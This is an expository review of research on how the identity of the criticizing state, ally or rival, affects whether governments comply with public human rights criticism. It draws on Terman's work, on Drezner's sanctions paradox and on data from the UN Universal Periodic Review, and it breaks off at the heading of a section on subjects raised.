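# How the identity of the shaming state shapes compliance or defiance

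## What shaming between states is and how its effects are counted

Governments often criticize one another in public over torture, elections, pollution or the treatment of minorities. Political scientists call this naming and shaming, or simply shaming, and have argued for decades about whether it works. One body of research holds that its success depends heavily on who is speaking, and that a government that would concede a point to a friend will reject the same point from an adversary. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote in Public Seminar that criticism between friends and allies is more credible and so more effective, but rarer, while shaming aimed at rivals is widespread and often backfires. *Backlash* (Terman 2016), her earlier doctoral dissertation, concluded that the critic matters as much as the criticism in human rights disputes.

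That claim is hard to test because researchers must decide what counts as shaming, what counts as a response, and which states count as allies or rivals. They have made these choices differently enough that two studies of "the effect of shaming" may measure different things.

### Public criticism, private diplomacy and pressure

Shaming is public criticism of a state, called the target, for breaking a norm, and is meant to change the target's conduct. Terman's dissertation describes it as disapproval of particular behavior with an appeal to collective standards. A state that complains that a new tariff hurts its exporters is therefore doing ordinary bargaining unless it also claims that the tariff breaks a rule.

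*The ethics of diplomatic criticism* (Pattison 2015) defines naming and shaming by states as identifying and publicly criticizing offenders, and distinguishes it from dialogue, mediation, the downgrading of political ties, economic sanctions and war. Because shaming is public, it also differs from private diplomacy, in which an ambassador might raise a prisoner's case confidentially and the target can give way without others seeing it. Sanctions do material harm and conditions on aid threaten to withhold a benefit, while shaming on its own puts only the target's standing at risk.

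In practice, governments mix these tools. Pattison notes that sanctions can express disapproval only if someone also explains publicly what they are for. When a target gives way after both a denunciation and a threat to its aid budget, researchers cannot attribute the change to the denunciation alone. Criticism from a patron may exert some of the same pressure even without a threat. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, suggest that a state that depends on another for arms or aid may read its supplier's criticism as a sign that the relationship is in danger. Words and material pressure are therefore probably hardest to separate when the critic is an ally, which makes it difficult to compare the effects of words alone.

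In the definition, "meant to change its conduct" refers to the purpose the critic professes. Terman argues in Public Seminar that governments frequently shame to satisfy an audience at home or to damage a rival, with little hope of changing what the target does. Criticism that doesn't change the target's conduct may therefore still achieve what the critic wanted.

Most of this research concerns human rights. Terman's dissertation is deliberately limited to norms with low material stakes for the target, and it leaves open whether the same mechanisms apply to national security or international trade.

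### Four different things a study can count

Compliance means that the target state changes its conduct in the direction the critic asked for. Defiance means that it openly refuses to change or moves further from the critic's demand. Backlash means that the criticism increases support among the target's public for its government or for the criticized policy.

Not all scholars use the words this way. Terman's dissertation uses "defiance" only for an increase in the offending behavior, or in commitment to it, caused by a proud reaction against the critic, and "backlash" for worsening human rights practices. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, groups backlash with anger and resistance, and expects all three especially when cultural outsiders appear to condemn local social practices. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, uses "backlash" for a reaction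 in public opinion. A reported backlash can therefore mean harsher repression in one study and more favorable survey answers in another.

Behind the vocabulary lie four outcomes: what a government says, what it formally accepts, what its public thinks, and what it does. They can come apart badly. In 2009 Ugandan legislators had before them a bill against homosexuality that in some versions carried the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and several donors suspended aid. By Terman's account in Public Seminar, many Ugandans took the condemnation as bullying and the bill became a symbol of sovereignty. Parliament eventually passed it unanimously, although President Museveni had wanted something milder, and the measure later fell on a technicality. A pollster would have recorded backlash. Someone coding the parliamentary vote would have recorded defiance, and someone who looked only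 at whether the law survived might have recorded a success for the donors. (The aid cuts make it impossible to say how much of any of this the criticism caused.)

Formal acceptance is the outcome researchers can count most easily, because the United Nations runs a review of human rights records, the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which the target must answer each recommendation from other states. Terman and Voeten cite a calculation by UPR Info, a non-profit organization that tracks the reviews. About two and a half years on, governments had fully or partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 percent of those they had not. Acceptance is therefore an informative but imperfect indicator of conduct. The gap does not prove that accepting a recommendation causes a government to act on it, since governments readily accept recommendations to do what they already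 planned. Terman and Voeten treat acceptance as a meaningful sign of compliance but not as compliance itself, which seems right.

Gruffydd-Jones divides public opinion into views of the criticized policy, views of the government in general, and support for activism on the issue. The distinction mattered in an experiment in which Chinese internet users read American criticism of their government's early response to COVID-19. Among those who would have preferred not to read it, the criticism raised support for the government but barely changed satisfaction with its handling of the pandemic. A survey cannot show whether either kind of opinion then changes policy.

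### Sorting states into allies and rivals

Here, an ally is a state with close security, political or economic ties to the target, with or without a treaty. A rival is a state in lasting strategic competition with the target. Researchers have to code these relationships for thousands of pairs of countries, so they use several proxies.

The simplest measure of ties between critic and target is whether they share a formal military alliance. Terman and Voeten take a yes-or-no record of this from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on conflict and alliances. This record misses close partners that never signed a treaty, and it treats deep and shallow commitments alike. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) points out that most of Russia's alliances look nothing like the Franco-Russian one. The data can also be out of date,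 since the software package described in that note covers alliances only through 2018.

Data on arms and aid show which state supplies the other. Terman and Voeten record separately whether the critic supplies weapons to the target and whether the target supplies the critic, and they calculate what share of the target's aid comes from the critic. A client has more to lose from a quarrel than its patron does, and a treaty variable does not capture this difference. The volume of ordinary trade is a weaker guide to how well two governments get on. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2026), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, find that political alignment accounts for only 2.2 percent of the variation in trade between pairs of major economies.

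The most widely used measure comes from votes in the UN General Assembly. Statisticians estimate for each country an "ideal point", a position on a scale, much as they place members of the US Congress from liberal to conservative. Affinity between two states is then the distance between their points with the sign reversed:

affinity = −|position of critic − position of target|

The model uses resolutions that return each year in identical wording to separate changes in a country's position from changes in the agenda. Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026), written by the database's maintainer, gives a recent example. In 2025 the United States switched its vote on 12 repeated resolutions, more than in any earlier year, while 104 countries, including its main allies, switched on none. The distance between the United States and those allies grew because the United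 States had moved. A list of treaties would not show this change.

Newer scores start from events. Fan and colleagues had a language model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compile 833,485 major political events between pairs of states from 1950 to 2024 and grade each from −10 (most conflictual) to +10 (most cooperative). They average the year's grades, divide by ten, and blend the result with the past:

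score this year = (1 − w) × score last year + w × this year's average

The weight w is this year's share of a running total of events, in which older events count 30 percent less with each passing year. For a pair of states with the same number of events every year, w settles at 0.3. The US–China entry for 2024 has seven events. Three are cooperative, such as a meeting of defense chiefs (+4.5), and four are conflictual, from new American tariffs (−6.5) to Chinese military drills around Taiwan (−8.0). The seven scores average about −2.4, which enters the formula as −0.24.

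Checks on using a language model to write the historical record are reassuring. In an audit of a companion database, reported in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan 2026), human coders' yearly scores correlated at 0.80 with the model's and at 0.76 with each other's, and the auditors found three fabricated records among 856. The scores pose a different problem for studying shaming, because public criticism is itself one of the events they count. Fan's list for the United States and Russia in 2022, for example, includes President Biden calling President Putin a "war criminal", graded −5.5. Sorting pairs of states into friends and rivals by the same year's score therefore partly sorts them by how much they criticize each other. It would be better to use the score from a year or more before.

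### When two measures disagree: the United States and China

Fan and colleagues plot their event score for the United States and China against the distance between the two countries' UN votes. The two series broadly move together, but they diverge in two periods that matter to anyone studying American criticism of China. In the mid-1990s, the countries' votes moved sharply apart while the event score reflected cooperation and growing commercial ties. After 2018, with the trade war and rising tension over Taiwan, the event score worsened markedly while the voting distance hardly changed. If Beijing had grown more defiant after 2018, that would look like the effect of a worsening relationship to a researcher using the event score, but like the effect of something else to one using the votes.

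This pair is not unusual. Across all pairs of countries, Fan and colleagues find that the correlation between the two kinds of distance has averaged only 0.06 since the 1960s. India and Pakistan vote alike, as do Greece and Türkiye. The two kinds of distance differ because votes measure agreement about world affairs, while treaties, arms sales and events measure a relationship. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Geopolitical Alignments* (2026) draws this distinction and gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which is aligned with China ideologically and with the United States through security ties. The claim being tested is about relationships, so the second group of measures seems to fit it better, though a government may also find it easier to dismiss criticism from a state whose worldview it rejects.

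Most pairs of states are neither allies nor rivals, so the absence of an alliance usually means indifference rather than rivalry. A finding that targets accept more from their allies than from everyone else would not show whether they accept less from a rival than from a country with which they have few dealings. Scholars have compiled separate lists of strategic rivalries, but these too record only whether a rivalry exists in a given year, not how intense it is.

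### Why a raw comparison misleads

Even with perfect labels, directly comparing how often targets accept criticism from allies and from rivals would be misleading, because critics choose whom to criticize and over what, which creates a selection effect. Terman and Voeten sort UPR recommendations into three levels of severity. Targets accept 96 percent of the mildest, which offer praise or ask for almost nothing, 84 percent of the middle group, and 56 percent of those that demand a change of behavior.

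In an invented example, an ally sends a hundred recommendations, of which 40 are mild, 40 middling and 20 demanding. A rival also sends a hundred, of which 10 are mild, 30 middling and 60 demanding. If the target treats both critics alike and applies the usual acceptance rate at each level, it will accept about 83 of the ally's recommendations and 68 of the rival's. The 15-point gap arises because the rival's recommendations are more demanding, not because of who sent them.

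Real critics behave somewhat like this. Terman and Voeten find that states criticize their strategic partners less harshly. According to *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), states also tend to press adversaries on sensitive issues that threaten the target regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. Targets would therefore refuse more of a rival's demands even if they didn't know who made them.

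The usual remedy is to compare similar recommendations. Terman and Voeten hold constant each recommendation's severity and its subject, in eight broad categories, along with stable traits of both countries. This removes much of the distortion, but recommendations within a category can still differ. A demand to amend a press law and a demand to free the leader of the opposition could both count as severe recommendations about speech and political participation, though no government would find them equally easy to grant. Survey experimenters can avoid the problem entirely because they write the criticism themselves and can attribute the same words to an ally or a rival. However, they observe only respondents' opinions, which are one of the four outcomes and an imperfect guide to what a government does.

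## Why criticism from an ally and from a rival should work differently

If a government accepts a demand from an ally but refuses the same demand from a rival, its relationship with each state must affect what it gains or loses by complying. Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) offers the fullest account of how this might happen. It begins with the critic, because a target's response depends partly on why it thinks the critic spoke up.

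### What critics gain and lose

Criticizing another government carries risks, which Terman, in Public Seminar, calls enforcement costs. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, Saudi Arabia threatened the United States with economic retaliation for its criticism. Many Muslim-majority states have kept quiet about China's treatment of its Uyghur minority for fear of similar retaliation. These risks grow with the value of the relationship, so a government that has few dealings with the target risks little by criticizing it.

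Terman weighs these costs against three possible benefits: a change in the target's behavior, credit from voters or other governments for upholding a norm, and damage to the target's standing. A critic that wants to stigmatize a rival can benefit even when the rival refuses to change, because each new violation gives the critic more to condemn. Keen (2025), in a review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, finds this the most alarming benefit.

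An ally has a lot to lose by criticizing and little to gain from the target's disgrace, so it usually speaks only when it cares a great deal about the conduct or when its voters are too angry to ignore. A rival has little to lose and benefits from the disgrace itself, so rivals should criticize more often and more harshly than allies do.

In *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, an episode of the podcast Big Brains, Terman compares two cases, each involving an authoritarian Middle Eastern state and the same Western onlookers. Presidents Trump and Biden both hesitated to punish Saudi Arabia over Khashoggi's killing. Western governments, especially European ones, loudly condemned Iran in 2010 and 2011 after an Iranian court sentenced Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani to death by stoning for adultery. The comparison is useful but imperfect because Ashtiani, unlike Khashoggi, was still alive.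 Foreigners who hoped to save her had a reason to speak up about Iran that had nothing to do with rivalry.

Friends do sometimes criticize each other. *Friendly advice* (2024) examines criticism by the UN Committee against Torture, a body of experts from different countries, between 2001 and 2022. Committee members criticized a state more when it was a trade partner of their home country, but tended to use a milder, "socializing" style. Trade is a weak sign of friendship and the experts do not speak for their governments, so this does not refute Terman. But it suggests that targets may listen to friends because friends are more polite.

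### The target's choice as a comparison

Terman expects one of three responses from a target, according to Aloisi (2024), in a review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. The target may comply, deflect the criticism by minimizing or justifying what it did, or defy it. A simple inequality shows when complying makes sense. The target concedes when

R + A > P + W

Here R is the value of the relationship at stake: the trade, arms, aid or diplomatic support that the target expects to lose by refusing, taking into account the chance that the critic will really withdraw it. A is the value of approval from the critic and from other states or publics that watch the dispute and whose opinion the target values. P is the harm to the target from changing the policy, such as weaker control over opponents or the anger of supporters who liked the policy. W is the harm from looking weak, both to foreign governments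 that may then press harder and to citizens who think their leaders have bowed to outsiders.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reform would cost the target 4 units. With an ally, R is 5, A is 2 and W is 1, so the target compares 7 with 5 and concedes. With a rival, R is 1, A is 1 and W is 3, so it compares 2 with 7 and refuses. If the reform costs 10, perhaps because it means freeing a politician who could win the next election, the target refuses both critics. With these numbers, the ally can obtain only reforms that cost less than 6. The rival can't obtain even a reform that costs the target nothing, because looking weak outweighs everything the rival offers. Criticism from a rival could therefore delay a change that the government was ready to make anyway.

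The inequality distinguishes when a government concedes from when it refuses, but it does not explain why a government would behave worse. Behaving worse makes sense only if the violation itself brings some reward, usually at home.

### Giving way to a rival invites the next demand

The argument about looking weak abroad is older than the research on shaming. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) developed it for economic coercion, in which one state threatens to disrupt trade, aid or finance unless another meets a political demand. A target that expects many more disputes with the same state has two reasons to hold out. A concession would strengthen an opponent and teach it that pressure works. A target expects fewer disputes with an ally, so these concerns matter less and it gives more weight to immediate losses.

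The prospect of future disputes also makes rivals more willing to threaten sanctions, even when the sanctions would hurt them almost as much as the target. Allies hold back unless sanctions would hurt the target badly and themselves very little. Drezner therefore expects coercion to be most common between rivals, where it achieves least, which is the pattern Terman later described for shaming. Because allies mostly make threats that are likely to work, their success rate overstates how effective their threats would be in general.

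Drezner opens by contrasting Iraq and Israel. UN sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product, but it gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States, acting alone, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel until it stopped building settlements in the occupied territories, and Israel agreed to a freeze in August 1992. The contrast is weaker than it looks because surrendering a conquered country is a much bigger concession than a building freeze, and because Israel gave way only after Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir, who had refused the American demand, lost an election and Yitzhak Rabin replaced him. Two cases also cannot establish the theory. Better support comes from the statistical tests in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998),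 which strongly favored the prediction that targets concede less when they expect frequent conflict with the sender.

*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book about coercion over nuclear weapons, explains such failures differently. It argues that targets often defy demands because they expect punishment whatever they do. Saddam Hussein made some concessions on Iraq's weapons programs in the 1990s but stopped once he decided that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. He and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya both made concessions after learning how much their adversaries already knew, which suggests that they feared being punished for new revelations more than looking easy to push around. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 after the Obama administration separated that demand from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy.

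Rivals of the United States made concessions in all these cases, so rivalry doesn't rule them out. A rival may succeed if it asks for one thing and the target believes it will stop there. But these governments faced sanctions or the threat of force, which an adversary can lift in return for compliance. A state that only criticizes has less to offer in return, and if it benefits from the target's disgrace, it has good reason to move on to the next fault. I expect targets of shaming to be even less confident that a rival will stop, but the nuclear cases can't show that.

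### An ally has something to withdraw

Governments depend on one another for security, trade, membership of organizations and prestige. *The shamer's dilemma* (Conley Tyler, 2026) quotes Terman as writing that if a country behaves badly in others' eyes, "relational goods can be withdrawn or withheld." An ally usually supplies more of these goods than a rival does, so its criticism can exert pressure even without a threat.

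The Khashoggi case shows why this argument is appealing and why it is hard to prove. Aloisi reports that Terman suggests Saudi Arabia released some political dissidents in response to American criticism, and that it would have reformed more if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure instead of recognizing the crown prince's immunity. That may be right, but nobody can observe the effects of a policy Washington didn't pursue. The Saudi government may equally have judged that the United States needed the relationship too much to damage it. Trump had said openly that he would not risk Saudi spending and low oil prices.

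This supports a competing prediction, that targets will ignore their allies because allies are unlikely to carry out their threats. In the inequality, R depends on both the size of the possible loss and its likelihood. In a hypothetical case, an ally provides benefits worth 50 but has only a 2 percent chance of withdrawing them, so the target's expected loss is 1. A rival whose trade is worth 10, but who has a 30 percent chance of cutting it off, creates an expected loss of 3 and has more leverage. If allied criticism works because the target values the relationship, a client should yield to its arms supplier more readily than the supplier yields to the client, even though the same treaty binds both.

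### Criticism that costs the critic is easier to believe

Because friends pay more to speak, their criticism tells listeners more. In an invented example, observers suspect a government of torturing prisoners and put the chance that it really has done so at 0.3. An ally would speak up with a chance of 0.6 if the violation is real and 0.1 if it isn't. A rival would speak up with a chance of 0.9 if it is real and 0.7 if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance of a real violation after each has spoken:

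ally: (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

rival: (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36

The ally's criticism more than doubles the observers' estimate of the chance of a violation, while the rival's barely changes it. The rival is more likely than the ally to criticize a real violation, but it criticizes nearly as often when there has been none. Because the rival criticizes so readily, its silence is informative. The chance of a violation falls to about 0.13 if the rival says nothing, compared with 0.16 if the ally says nothing.

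The target government usually knows whether it has tortured anyone, but it can learn from an ally's criticism how much the ally cares. In *When does shaming work*, an interview with UChicago News, Terman says that leaders typically criticize their friends only when they feel strongly about the norm. An ally's criticism can thus have two separate effects, changing what citizens and other states believe about the facts and what the target's leaders believe about the ally. Iran's stoning sentence was public record, so no critic, however credible, could have added much to what people knew about it.

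A rival can also be credible. If it criticized its own partners just as readily and spoke only when it had good evidence, its chances would be closer to the ally's in the example, and it would be nearly as believable. Sympathetic outsiders, meanwhile, can lose credibility. When a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery in 2002, foreign campaigners circulated incorrect information about the case. According to Aloisi, Nigerians then accused local activists of helping to spread falsehoods, and the activists asked the foreigners to stop.

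### Defying a rival wins support at home

Many people resent foreigners telling their country what to do. A leader who resists can claim to be defending the nation, while complying lets domestic opponents call the government weak. Keen quotes Terman as saying that politicians in this position cannot give in "without being perceived as kowtowing to the enemy." Keen also cites Andrew Mwenda, a Ugandan journalist, who believes President Museveni signed the 2014 law against homosexuality because President Obama had threatened him in public.

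Ashtiani's case in Iran allows a rough comparison between critics. Terman told Big Brains that Iran's senior leaders probably didn't care much about Ashtiani herself, but could not yield once the case had become a public contest with the West. Brazil, which was on better terms with Iran, then offered her asylum, and Iran did not carry out the stoning. Terman believes Brazil's pressure was much more effective than France's. But Brazil joined in after others had already made the execution more damaging for Iran, and it offered Iran a way out instead of another condemnation. Either of these could explain the result, even if Brazil's better relations with Iran made no difference.

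Leaders who benefit from foreign criticism may also seek it. In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview published by CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, Terman suggests that President Putin probably did this with Russia's law against "gay propaganda", which drew Western condemnation and likely made him more popular. Such cases complicate the evidence, because when a government breaks a norm to draw complaints from its rivals, the violation and the complaint will appear together in the data even though the complaint didn't provoke the violation in the usual sense.

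None of this helps a leader unless the public hears about the criticism. In the Chinese experiment, only reluctant readers rallied to the government, so Gruffydd-Jones infers that leaders who want a backlash must push the story through popular media. A government that would rather comply quietly can try to keep the criticism out of the news. Terman suggests in the CISAC interview that democracies may be especially prone to defiance because their leaders depend more on voters.

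When the critic is an ally, voters can punish a leader for defiance rather than rally behind him. According to Drezner, American and Israeli officials agree that Shamir lost the 1992 election because he refused to freeze settlements. If so, the Israeli public chose a leader who could repair the relationship over one who stood up to foreign pressure.

### Shame, emotion and group identity

In Terman's account, governments mostly respond to criticism by calculating what they stand to gain or lose. Snyder starts from the emotion of shame and is more pessimistic about shaming in general. He uses "shaming" more narrowly than most political scientists, to mean emotionally charged criticism that denounces or humiliates. Psychologists distinguish guilt, which concerns a bad action, from shame, which concerns a flaw in the person. People can make amends for an action, but someone who feels accused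 of being defective may see nothing to fix, and is more likely to become angry, deny the charge or take pride in the behavior.

Snyder extends this to nations through social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed from experiments that sorted strangers into meaningless groups. Participants favored their own group when dividing resources, even when this left the group with less overall. If people draw self-esteem from their group's standing, they will feel an attack on their country as an attack on themselves. Later laboratory work has examined whether people take criticism of their group better from an insider.

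Snyder doubts that audiences can separate criticism of officials from criticism of their nation, though critics usually say they are targeting only the officials. He looked at the ten most recent Human Rights Watch reports as of March 2019 and judged that in all ten, the government's conduct reflected attitudes widespread in society. Citizens who shared those attitudes had reason to feel that the reports were about them. Local leaders can then recruit supporters by defending tradition against foreign contempt, and if they build lasting movements or institutions, the backlash may outlast the original dispute.

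The manner of criticism can matter even when the critic stays the same. Snyder cites research on British churches that campaigned against female genital cutting in Kenya in the 1920s and 1930s. By the end of the century, the rate of cutting had fallen to 35 percent in a region where the clergy discussed the practice with local people, but remained around 60 percent in one where they shamed and excommunicated people. The critics were outsiders in both places, so their identity cannot explain the gap. But the regions may have differed in other ways over those decades, and the same research found that intentions to abandon cutting were most closely related to mothers' outside income and access to world media.

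Snyder allows that shaming can work, and says it is more likely to when it is respectful, concerns particular conduct, and comes from an insider or a highly respected outsider. Chinese nationalists helped end foot-binding by arguing that it made China look backward to the world, which appealed to national pride. *Failing the state self*, a newer study, distinguishes four types of state shame with different effects, which is another reason not to assume that states will automatically respond with anger.

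A state can be an outsider in Snyder's sense without being a rival in Terman's. The United States, for example, is Saudi Arabia's strategic partner but a cultural outsider there. If Washington condemned a Saudi religious practice, Terman's theory would predict a better chance of success than if an adversary made the same complaint, while Snyder's would still predict resentment. The two theories' predictions are more similar when an ally criticizes a specific act in measured terms, as allies tend to do.

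### When a rival might be heeded

A target that doesn't value a rival's approval may still care how other states react to the rival's accusations. If two states are competing for the friendship of a third, one can embarrass the other in front of it. The target then reforms to keep the third state's goodwill, so A in the inequality can be large even though the critic's own opinion doesn't matter to the target. Soviet criticism of racial segregation in the United States, made while both powers were courting newly independent countries, is a likely example.

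The rival still has to persuade the audience. In the credibility example, its word alone raised the estimated chance of a violation only from 0.30 to 0.36, so it needs photographs, documents or witnesses that others can check. The target can also try to discredit the critic. Aloisi describes how China answered American accusations about Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, by pointing to American imperialism and the treatment of minorities in the United States.

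States can gain foreign support by defying criticism. Russia's law won sympathy from countries that regarded Western views on sexuality as cultural imperialism, and Terman told CISAC that states are more likely to resist a norm when they have allies who feel the same way. A critic with a poor relationship to the target can sometimes work through a state that has a better one. Conley Tyler recounts an example from Terman's book in which South Africa agreed to sponsor a resolution about another African country, on the assumption that it would carry more weight than one from a European state.

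### How evidence could tell the explanations apart

All of these arguments can explain, after the fact, why a target listened to an ally or ignored a rival. We can tell them apart more easily by asking what else should be true if each one is correct.

| Explanation | The target should concede more when | The gap between ally and rival should shrink when |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions invite further demands | it expects few future disputes with the critic | the rival can convincingly promise to stop at one demand |
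| A valued relationship is at stake | it depends on the critic more than the critic depends on it | the ally would not really withdraw anything |
| Costly criticism is more believable | the facts or the critic's motives are in doubt | independent evidence settles the facts and the rival has a record of even-handedness |
| Defiance wins support at home | few citizens hear the criticism | the critic speaks privately |
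| Shaming threatens group identity | the critic is respectful and addresses specific conduct | both critics are outsiders and use the same tone |
| A third party is watching | it values the audience's opinion and the audience shares the norm | the rival can prove its case to that audience |

Private criticism is a particularly useful test of why leaders resist rivals. If they resist mainly to please voters, they should be much more flexible in private. If they resist because a concession would encourage the rival, privacy should help less, since the rival will still know that they gave way. An ally keeps its leverage in private, but a confidential complaint is easier for it to make than a public one, and so is weaker evidence of how strongly it feels.

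How demanding a recommendation is can also help show why a target rejects it. A target that refuses a rival's demanding recommendations may dislike the policies. If it also refuses trivial ones that it accepts from other states, fear of looking weak is a better explanation. Survey experiments are well suited to studying credibility and national pride, but much less so to studying leverage, because respondents don't have an arms supply or an aid budget to lose.

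## What states accept from allies and rivals in United Nations human rights reviews

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) has given researchers tens of thousands of formal answers from governments to named critics. The General Assembly created the review in 2006 together with the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states that replaced the Commission on Human Rights. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had complained that governments joined the Commission to protect themselves from criticism or to criticize others, and he hoped a review of every country by its peers would be less political.

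Terman and Voeten think this hope was based on a misunderstanding of the process, which is political by design. They quote Sergio Vieira de Mello, then the UN's human rights chief, who said in 2003 that government delegates accusing one another of being political were "a bit like fish criticizing one another for being wet."

### How a review works

Each country is reviewed about every four and a half years. The Council's working group holds three two-week sessions a year, reviews up to 16 countries at each, and draws lots to set the order. Before a session, the country under review writes a report on itself. The UN human rights office compiles what other UN bodies have found, and a third document summarizes submissions from non-governmental organizations and national human rights institutions.

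The review lasts three and a half hours. The state under review has 70 minutes, and other governments share the remaining 140. Any UN member may speak, whether or not it sits on the Council, but each speaker gets only about three minutes, and only what delegates say aloud enters the record. Most speakers use part of their time to recommend actions, such as ratifying a treaty or ending executions. Three states chosen by lot then compile the recommendations in a report that shows which country made each one.

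The state under review must answer every recommendation. It "supports" the recommendations it commits to carrying out and "notes" the rest (Bueno de Mesquita, Thomas and colleagues, 2018, *Monitoring the sustainable development goals through human rights accountability reviews*). It can also accept a recommendation in part or ask for time to consider it (Sekalala, Masud and Thomas Bosco, 2020, *Human rights mechanisms for anti-corruption, transparency and accountability*). At its next review, it must report on what it has done since.

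The lists are long. At one session in January 2018, Sekalala and colleagues counted 2,632 recommendations to 14 countries, or nearly 190 each.

### Many critics, one target, one afternoon

In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), allies and rivals criticize a government on the same afternoon about the same record, and the government has to answer both. In ordinary diplomacy, they usually criticize it in different years and over different events, and it can ignore either of them. The government's wealth, its type of government and the state of its prisons are the same for every critic in the UPR, so these can't explain why it accepts more from one critic than from another. Researchers also know which governments could have spoken and didn't.

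Accepting a recommendation in Geneva is much easier for a government than freeing a prisoner in the middle of a public quarrel. Everyone also knows months ahead that criticism is coming, which probably weakens its effect somewhat. The difference between how governments respond to allies and to rivals may therefore be smaller in the UPR than in a live dispute.

States under review can also influence who speaks. Terman and Voeten point out that because time is short, a government has good reason to ask its friends to fill the session with praise, and the friends often expect the same when they are reviewed. When Tunisia, then a dictatorship, was reviewed in 2008, 64 states spoke and more than 50 congratulated it. Japan, an aid donor, called Tunisia a model of democracy. France, another donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and free expression.

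### Friends ask for less

Tunisia could be an extreme case, so Terman and Voeten tested the pattern on 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. These cover the first review of 192 countries and the second review of 112. Researchers at UPR Info, the organization that tracks the reviews, had labeled each recommendation by subject and by the kind of action it requested, judging the action mainly by the first verb.

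Terman and Voeten reduced the action labels to the three levels of severity described earlier, scored from 1 to 3. Severity here measures how much the critic asks for and is a poor measure of how rude the critic is. A polite request that a government abolish the death penalty would score a 3, while a furious speech that ends by suggesting technical assistance would score a 1.

For each review, Terman and Voeten listed every other UN member as a potential critic, which gave 58,224 pairs of states. Potential critics made a recommendation in only a quarter of these pairs. Studying only the states that spoke could mislead, because a state may stay silent rather than criticize a friend harshly. They therefore used the Heckman selection model, which first estimates whether a state will speak and then how severe its recommendation will be, correcting the second estimate for the first.

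The method needs a factor that makes a state more likely to speak without affecting what it says, and Terman and Voeten chose membership of the Human Rights Council. This choice is reasonable but risky, because if governments still seek seats for the reasons Annan gave, members may differ from other states in how harshly they speak as well as in how often. Terman and Voeten reduce this problem by adjusting for each critic's usual severity, so they are partly comparing the same state on and off the Council.

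The measures of closeness were UN voting, military alliances, arms sales and aid. A critic one standard deviation closer to the target in its voting was 0.13 points less severe on a three-point severity scale, a modest difference equal to about a quarter of the typical variation the model leaves unexplained. Military allies were only 0.04 points less severe. States that bought arms from the target were also slightly less severe, but states that sold it arms were not.

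The estimated effect of aid, 0.82 points, is for a donor that spends its entire aid budget on the target. A donor that spends a tenth of its budget there would be about 0.08 points gentler.

Friendly states were more likely to comment in a review, and their comments were gentler. This fits the expectation that allies criticize less, because a state that comments only to offer praise still counts as taking part. But allies do sometimes make serious demands. Terman and Voeten count 1,454 recommendations at the highest level of severity from military allies and 339 from arms suppliers, enough to study how targets respond to them.

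### Friends get more of what they ask for

The second analysis estimates the chance that the target accepts each recommendation. It controls for the recommendation's severity and subject, the two countries' stable traits, how much better the critic's human rights record is than the target's, whether the two states are in the same region, and whether the critic faces its own review that year. The remaining variation should mostly reflect something specific to the pair. The table gives Terman and Voeten's estimates from the version that includes every kind of tie at once.

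| Tie between critic and target | Change in chance of acceptance, all recommendations | Change in chance of acceptance, most demanding recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation closer in UN voting | +6 points | +8 points |
| Formal military alliance | +1 (could be chance) | +2 (could be chance) |
| Critic supplies arms to the target | +5 | +6 |
| Critic provides all of the target's aid, compared with none | +9 | +5 (could be chance) |

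What a critic asks for matters much more than who the critic is. States are 28 points less likely to accept a demand for a change of behavior than a recommendation at the mildest level. Compared with the baseline, they are 10 points more likely to accept a recommendation about women, children or trafficking, and 6 points less likely to accept one about migration. Being one standard deviation closer to the target raises a critic's chance of success by 6 points, so a critic would have to be between four and five standard deviations closer to offset the difference between a mild request and a demanding one. That advantage is still slightly larger than the 4 points that come with having a better human rights record than the target.

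The estimates fit the theory better for some ties than for others. The theory says a target gives way to protect a valuable relationship, so a military alliance should be one of the strongest predictors. Yet an alliance makes no clear difference unless the calculation leaves out UN voting, in which case it adds 3 points. Terman and Voeten suggest that states with similar interests both form alliances and vote alike, which makes the two hard to separate. But a government may also accept more from like-minded states simply because it agrees with them about what human rights require.

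The result for arms is better evidence of leverage, since buyers depend on their suppliers for spare parts and ammunition even when they disagree with their views. Terman and Voeten expected suppliers to influence buyers but not the reverse. Their published estimates of acceptance support the first part of that prediction but don't test the second, because they cover only recommendations from supplier to buyer. The result for aid is weak. A country that gets a fifth of its aid from one donor would be about 2 percentage points more likely to accept that donor's recommendations, and the estimate is statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

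None of these measures identifies rivals. The voting estimate assumes that each step away from the target in voting lowers the chance of acceptance by a similar amount, from friends through to opponents, so it can't show whether targets resist rivals or only favor friends.

Targets accept 96 percent of the mildest recommendations. This suggests that governments rarely refuse rivals on principle, since doing so would mean turning down even trivial requests. But the overall rate doesn't rule out such refusals. If rivals sent only a tenth of these recommendations and all the refusals went to rivals, targets would be rejecting 40 percent of what rivals sent.

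### Friends and rivals raise different subjects

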